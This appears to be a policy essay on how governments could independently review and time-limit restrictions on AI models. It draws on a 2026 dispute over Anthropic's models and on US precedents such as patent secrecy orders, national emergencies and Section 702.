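Most judges cannot test an AI model themselves, so they need reliable evidence from someone who can. In the United States, the main civilian tester is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the centre had roughly 30 staff in July and had received about $30 million since 2024. Its British counterpart spends about ten times as much. The centre had still completed more than 40 evaluations and had agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

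The centre is not independent, however, because the commerce secretary can dismiss its head at will. In June the secretary was Lutnick, who signed the order restricting Anthropic's models. Even if the centre's researchers tested Anthropic's safeguards and found them strong, they could not overrule Lutnick and did not have to publish a finding that embarrassed him.

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these do not show whether the developer is obeying the law, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate serious risks across the EU, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons and set a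 deadline. A developer that refuses can be fined, but can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

These powers became enforceable only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is also their regulator. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but doesn't define the phrase. A developer might, for instance, offer an evaluator an ordinary account even if finding a serious flaw requires a version with the safeguards switched off.

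### Rasser's review agency

Froman argues in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that without proper legislation the US government will keep resorting to export controls and supply-chain designations that do not fit the problem. Rasser, of the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, wants Congress instead to create an independent agency to review the security of advanced models, and to pass a separate, narrow law allowing emergency restrictions. The agency could build on the existing centre's staff and methods.

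The agency would normally review a model for 30 days before release, mostly while the developer ran its own safety tests. If someone later reported an acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to decide whether the report was credible. It could then issue a temporary order to reduce the danger while independent experts checked its finding. The order would lapse unless the agency published or delivered a written determination within 30 days. The government would carry the burden of proof throughout, and courts could review the result.

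Rasser also proposes a range of responses, so that officials do not have to choose between doing nothing and switching a model off.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | Repair and monitoring |
| A moderate increase in what a malicious user can do | Conditional release, narrower access and more detailed logs |
| A highly dangerous ability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and compulsory repairs |
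| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, a classified review and referral to other departments |

Lutnick's June letter reached Anthropic on a Friday, so a 72-hour review under Rasser's timetable would have ended on Monday evening. If the agency had accepted Anthropic's account of a narrow jailbreak, it would have ordered a repair and left Fable 5 online. If it had accepted David Sacks's description of a usable cyberweapon, it could have restricted the model until mid-July, about two weeks longer than the actual controls lasted. Rasser's system would not necessarily have produced a better outcome for Anthropic, but the company would have received a written explanation and a finding it could contest.

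### Amodei's outline

Amodei called for the government to have related powers before the June order. According to Rozenshtein, who filed a brief for Anthropic in the supply-chain case, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to stop a model's release if outside assessors found that it presented "unacceptable risks", with protection against political favouritism.

In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law he outlined would require risk assessments and outside testing at the leading AI companies, place evaluators inside them and let the government block risky training. It would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

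Rasser's agency would mostly deal with finished models, while Amodei's outline covers training and the use of AI inside a company. This matters because a model can be stolen or misused before its developer sells it. Evaluators inside a company would see much more than those who only receive a finished product, but they would work every day beside the people they were checking, which could make them less willing to report bad news.

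Anthropic has a stake in the proposal because it can afford compliance staff that a small competitor cannot, and a waiting period for every leading company could help the current leaders stay ahead. Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry's control of the rules meant to restrain it. But Anthropic would have to obey the same rules, and blocking its training could harm it far more than the June order did. The proposal's value depends on who would choose the evaluators and whether smaller companies could meet the requirements.

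### Can independent review work in practice?

Rasser responds to the charge that companies could capture a formal agency by describing how the June order came about. Amazon invests in Anthropic and also sells its own AI. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the jailbreak findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the government acted without publishing any independent confirmation. A formal agency would give one company more private influence than this only if it were very badly designed.

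He suggests several protections. The agency's leaders would serve staggered fixed terms and have to wait before taking jobs in the industry. Congress would fund the agency directly, so it would not depend on company fees. Several accredited evaluators would compete, the agency would publish unclassified findings, and Congress's auditors would review its work. Fixed terms may be the weakest protection. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep members of two independent agencies out of their jobs while they challenged their dismissals.

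Developers often spend months examining their own models, but Rasser argues that 72 hours would be enough for the agency because it would only have to check one reported flaw against results from its earlier review. This is reasonable for a model the agency already knows, but the check would be much harder for a model from a new company or an open-weight model that someone had modified. Seventy-two hours is also a long time to leave open a flaw that lets people attack hospitals. A law could allow one narrow measure immediately, such as blocking the type of request that exploits the flaw, while the rest of the model stays available.

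The shortage of experts is harder to solve. AI companies pay far more than the government, and clearance rules would exclude many foreign researchers. Rasser proposes higher salaries, a budget of $100 million a year and staff on loan from the NSA and national laboratories. Borrowing from the NSA would bring in skilled people quickly, but they would return to an agency that may have made the claim they reviewed. Strict limits on moving between government and industry would also discourage some of the few people qualified to do the work.

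Each additional reviewer could leak a dangerous method or a copy of the model. Rasser proposes that the agency run classified tests on its own secure computers. Reviewers could also work on the developer's premises without taking the model away.

### Closed hearings with security-cleared advocates

Courts have ways to examine secret evidence without publishing it. In Britain, a judge can hold part of a case in private and exclude the person or company challenging the government. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, sees the secret evidence and argues for the excluded side. The advocate can question officials, point out contradictions and argue that some of the material should not be secret.

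The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance for intelligence purposes, normally hears only from the government. Since a 2015 reform, its judges must appoint an outside adviser from a security-cleared panel when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless they find this inappropriate. They can also ask for technical advice.

Such a hearing could have tested the June order within days. A cleared engineer could have run Amazon's prompts on Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, and told the judge whether Fable 5 did anything the others could not. The advocate could then have asked officials why a repair would not be enough. Few people would have seen the method, and the restriction could have stayed in force during the hearing if the danger seemed urgent. These cases are rare, so a small panel would be enough. The court should choose its members so that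 the government does not decide who challenges its claims.

The main weakness is that special advocates generally cannot discuss the secret evidence with the people they represent. An advocate for Anthropic might hear that a classifier had failed and be unable to ask the engineers who built it whether the failure mattered. Britain's highest court partly addressed this problem in 2009, when it ruled that terrorism suspects under strict controls must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates useful instructions.

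American companies have some protection too. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned American company, to sell its wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2014 that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence and answer it, but the court would not review the president's judgement about the danger.

An AI developer often has a stronger claim to see the evidence than Ralls did, because it can't fix a flaw without knowing the details. The government has little reason to hide a working jailbreak from the company whose model it affects. It may have better reasons to conceal how it learned that a foreign group was using the jailbreak, and a cleared advocate could examine just that part.

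## Do time limits stop security measures from becoming permanent?

A restriction that was justified when it was approved can remain in force long after the danger has passed. Legislators use time limits to prevent this, because someone then has to decide whether to renew the measure. A limit can apply to a single order, such as a ban on discussing one invention, or to the legal power that lets officials issue such orders. The United States has decades of experience with both.

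### Why security measures persist

Officials may face an inquiry if they lift a control and someone later misuses the technology, but not if they keep the control and it prevents research. Suppose lifting a control would allow research worth $2 million but carry a 1% chance of $100 million in damage. The expected damage is $1 million, so the country would gain on average. But the official would get little credit for the research and most of the blame for any damage, so keeping the control is safer for the official.

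Agencies also come to rely on their powers. NPR's *A key US spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) reports the government's estimate that over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. An agency that depends so heavily on a law will fight to keep it, and may be right to do so. Companies can come to depend on a restriction too, if it keeps out a competitor's products.

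The people with the most reason to object to a security measure often cannot see the evidence for it. For example, the list of subjects that may lead to a patent secrecy order is classified, so inventors may not know why officials chose their applications and struggle to argue for release. According to Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, the last readable version of the list dates from 1971 and included inflatable boats and solar generators.

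A measure can also last because the danger persists. A nuclear warhead design may be as dangerous after 40 years as it was when new. A time limit is useful if it makes officials separate measures that are still needed from those they have forgotten.

### Patent secrecy orders

In peacetime, a secrecy order on an invention lasts up to a year. But under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the Patent Office "shall renew" the order if the agency that requested it decides the national interest still requires secrecy. An inventor can petition for release, but the Patent Office forwards the petition to a defence agency, which decides. The office expects about five petitions a year, according to the USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025).

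| Fiscal year (to 30 September) | New orders | Orders rescinded | In force at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 |
| 2025 | 102 | 30 | 6,543 |

The figures up to 2024 come from the Patent Office and are published in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The 2025 figures are less certain. The total comes from *Your patent sucks*, by the patent attorney Hansen (2026), and the numbers of new and rescinded orders come from an unsigned web article, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), which was apparently updated after that date. The 2025 figures are consistent with the official series, because 6,471 plus 102 new orders minus 30 rescinded ones is 6,543.

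From the end of fiscal 2020 to the end of fiscal 2024, officials imposed 629 secrecy orders and rescinded 73. The 40 they rescinded in 2024 were about 0.65% of the orders in force when the year began. At that rate, it would take more than a century to rescind half of them. Agencies rescinded a larger share in 2006: 81 orders, or about 1.6% of the total, based on figures in *Patent Office Reports on Invention Secrecy* (Aftergood, 2006).

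The yearly limit by itself seems to end almost no orders. If you add the 629 new orders to the 5,915 already in force and subtract the 73 rescissions, you get exactly 6,471. So no order lapsed because an agency failed to renew it, unless the Patent Office counts such cases as rescissions.

These figures make the system look harsher on inventors than it is, because most orders cover inventions that the government owns or paid for. Private inventors received only 55 of the 629 new orders, and none in 2024. Of the 356 new orders that year, 145 were of a type that mainly prevents illegal exports and lets the inventor use the technology as widely as possible. Another 94 covered classified information. An agency that has decided to keep a document classified will naturally renew the secrecy order on the matching patent application.

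Orders on private inventors would be a fairer test of the time limit, but the published figures show only how many orders officials impose each year, not how long they last.

### The 27-year emergency

The yearly limit did not apply for most of the Cold War. The law suspends it during a declared national emergency and for six months afterwards, and President Truman had declared one in December 1950. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, found that his declaration kept secrecy orders in force without review until March 1979.

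One secrecy order covered a patent application for radar-absorbing tiles that Conductron, a Michigan company, made for the F-111 aircraft. The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970, partly because technology had advanced, but the order kept the application secret until February 1975.

Between 1959 and 1978, the number of orders ranged from 4,100 to 5,100. In 1980, the first full year of annual renewals, it was about 3,500, apparently the lowest since 1951. This is the best evidence that even a weak time limit can work, because agencies seem to have dropped hundreds of unneeded orders once they had to look at each one.

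The effect did not last. The Federation of American Scientists counted 5,909 orders in force in 1993. The first review probably removed the most obviously outdated orders, and later reviews may have become routine. For some orders, renewal was routine from the start. In 1980 the Patent Office held two applications so secret that even examiners with security clearance could not read them. The chairman of the military's patent board told the committee that agencies automatically renewed the orders on these applications without review.

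### Yearly renewal by the president

Congress ended Truman's emergency through the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the act, a new emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. The president, who uses the emergency powers, therefore also decides whether to keep them. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have kept it in force for more than 45 years.

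Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and too few members voted to override him. But in 2023 President Biden signed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency.

Yearly renewals also kept American export controls in force after the main statute authorizing them lapsed in August 2001. President George W. Bush declared an emergency so that he could use emergency powers to continue the regulations. Presidents renewed that emergency every year until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, and they continued to renew it afterwards.

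### Surveillance laws with an end date

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Section 702, which lets intelligence agencies obtain foreigners' communications from American companies, has such a clause. The agencies also collect messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners, and many members of Congress want officials to get a warrant before searching for the Americans' messages.

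In April 2026 the House rejected both a five-year and an 18-month renewal, and Congress extended the law only until the end of the month, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026) reported. Congress then extended it for six more weeks, with the House voting 261 to 111, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026). Members of both parties blocked another extension, and the law lapsed on 12 June. The end date gave supporters of a warrant rule a chance to bargain that they would not have had under a permanent law.

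The surveillance continued despite the lapse, because a court had approved the programme in March for another 12 months and the law allows collection until that approval runs out. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that communications companies might try to stop cooperating and argue that the government could no longer compel them.

In November, intelligence officials asked Congress to restore the law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that on 18 November it was still unclear whether Congress would add the renewal to the annual defence bill. Adding it would weaken the sunset clause, because a member who opposed the renewal would have to vote against the whole bill.

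Sunset clauses in an earlier law, the Patriot Act of 2001, had mixed results. The act set end dates for 16 surveillance provisions, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It kept an end date for Section 215, which the NSA was using to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, exposed the programme in 2013. An independent oversight board then examined it and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress stopped the bulk collection in 2015 and let Section 215 lapse in 2020, except for existing investigations.

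Section 215 had been due to expire several times before the leak, and Congress had renewed it each time. The end date worked as a check only once people outside the agencies could see how officials used the power and how little it achieved.

### A temporary category for new technology

The export regulations have a temporary category called 0Y521 for items that officials want to control quickly but that no existing entry covers. The Commerce Department can add an item with the agreement of the Defense and State departments. The control lasts a year. If Commerce has not extended it or moved the item to a permanent entry by then, the item returns to the lightest level of export control.

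The department can extend the control for a second and a third year, but only if the United States has asked the relevant international export-control group to adopt the same control. After that, the department can extend it again only if the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security personally decides that security or foreign policy requires it. The department must publish every extension.

In January 2020 the department used this category for AI software that people can train to find objects in satellite and aerial images. The entry described a narrow kind of program, and the department later extended the control.

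The rules for 0Y521 make each extension harder to justify than the one before. They also involve other governments, whose experts can question whether the item is dangerous. But officials can still restrict an item indefinitely by moving it to an ordinary entry. To judge whether the time limit works, an outsider would need to know how many controls expired and how many items moved to ordinary entries.

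The Commerce Secretary's June 2026 letter to Anthropic had no such limit.

### What ended the controls that did end?

Some security restrictions have ended quickly or on a large scale. The Patent Office cancelled nearly all its wartime secrecy orders in November 1945, the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the Commerce Department withdrew its controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days.

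None of these restrictions ended because a set date arrived. In 1945 everyone could see that the war was over. In the encryption dispute, software companies could point to foreign competitors selling the same protection. In 2026 Anthropic named other models that could find the same software flaws, and a ban on a popular product was hurting an industry the administration wanted to promote. Outsiders could judge at least part of the case for each restriction, and in the two later disputes powerful companies wanted the restrictions lifted.

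The power to keep inventions secret outlasted even the release of 1945. Congress first allowed patent secrecy in 1917, and only in wartime. In 1951, a peace treaty with Japan was about to end the legal state of war and release the inventions still under secrecy orders. Congress passed a new law that year that let officials keep them secret in peacetime. The House committee later called it an anomaly that Congress had limited the power in wartime but now seemed to treat it as permanent in peacetime.

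Inventors under secrecy orders have few ways to build the kind of pressure that changed the encryption rules, because they cannot describe their inventions to journalists or investors and may never learn who else is in the same position. Those who attract attention do better. In 1978 the NSA had a secrecy order placed on the Phasorphone, a device for disguising voices on telephone calls. Its inventors went to the press, and the agency had the order lifted within months.

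A lawsuit can also end secrecy orders, though slowly. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. Officials made the invention secret in 2009, and the couple sued in 2014. Before a judge could rule on whether the orders were constitutional, the government settled, lifting them and paying the couple $63,000.

Time limits therefore matter most for restrictions that affect people with little influence, such as private inventors and small laboratories.

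### Four ways to design a time limit

| Design | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | The yearly limit on secrecy orders | Officials must act to keep the measure | The same agency can renew it as a routine |
| Renewal by a different body | Congress and Section 702 | Opponents can bargain for changes | Legislators may add it to a bill they need to pass |
| A rising burden of proof | The 0Y521 category | Each extension needs a better reason | Officials may make the measure permanent |
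| Published counts of renewals | Figures on secrecy orders | Outsiders can spot automatic renewals | Publication does not end anything |

Legislators can combine these designs. Rasser proposes emergency orders that expire and a sunset clause for his proposed review agency, so that Congress would have to decide whether to keep the agency.

Short time limits suit AI restrictions because the evidence behind them ages quickly. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the rate used earlier for chip thresholds, a training run would need about a sixth as many chips a year later. An order based on who could afford such a run might be out of date before its first yearly renewal.

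Who decides on renewal probably matters more than the length of the limit. For secrecy orders, Congress could give the decision to a small panel of security-cleared engineers who do not work for the agency that requested the order. If each of the 6,543 orders took an hour to review, the work would occupy about four people full-time for a year. Many would take less time because the need for secrecy is obvious, as with a warhead design. The panel could start with orders on private inventors and orders more than ten years old.

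A rising burden of proof could also work for restrictions on AI models. To renew a restriction for the first time, officials might have to show that the developer's repair had failed. For a second renewal, they might also have to test freely available foreign models and show that none had the same dangerous ability. After a year, the restriction could continue only if Congress voted for it. Officials could still act on the first day, when they may know very little.

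Published counts would be more useful if they included the age of each order and the number of petitions that agencies refused, and these figures would reveal nothing about the inventions. Officials do not seem to keep some basic records. When the Federation of American Scientists asked whether inventors had obtained patents on any of the inventions released in 2018, the Patent Office had no record of any. Without such records, nobody can tell whether officials released those inventions while they still had value.

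A law can also set a minimum duration for a restriction. The proposed ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China, for example, would last at least 18 months, so officials might have to maintain it even if Chinese companies could buy equally good chips at home.

### Would adversaries simply wait?

A known end date can help an adversary. A foreign army that expects a restriction to end in a year may postpone its project instead of abandoning it. A spy agency that has copied encrypted files can wait until someone publishes a way to read them.

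How much this matters depends on the purpose of the delay. If the government restricts an AI model so that hospitals can repair their software, an attacker gains little by waiting, provided the hospitals finish in time. Officials should therefore base the length of the restriction on how long the repairs will take, and check progress before it ends. But some information, such as a weapon design, stays dangerous however long an adversary waits, so a fixed end date would be a mistake. A yearly review would carry little risk, because agencies keep more than 99% of secrecy orders in force each year and an adversary could not sensibly plan around a release.

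With chips, the United States might even benefit if Chinese buyers wait. A Chinese company that expects to buy from Nvidia next year has less reason to commit to Huawei now. This effect may be small, since Beijing has held back imports of American chips that Washington was willing to allow.

American companies may also put off complying, because a data centre owner has little reason to install an expensive location check if the law requiring it will expire in six months. A longer first period would reduce this problem but delay the first review.

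A government can publish the general rule for secret measures and keep the individual dates private. Patent secrecy orders already work roughly this way. Anyone can read that an order lasts one year at a time, but a foreign intelligence agency does not know which inventions are under an order or when each order comes up for renewal.
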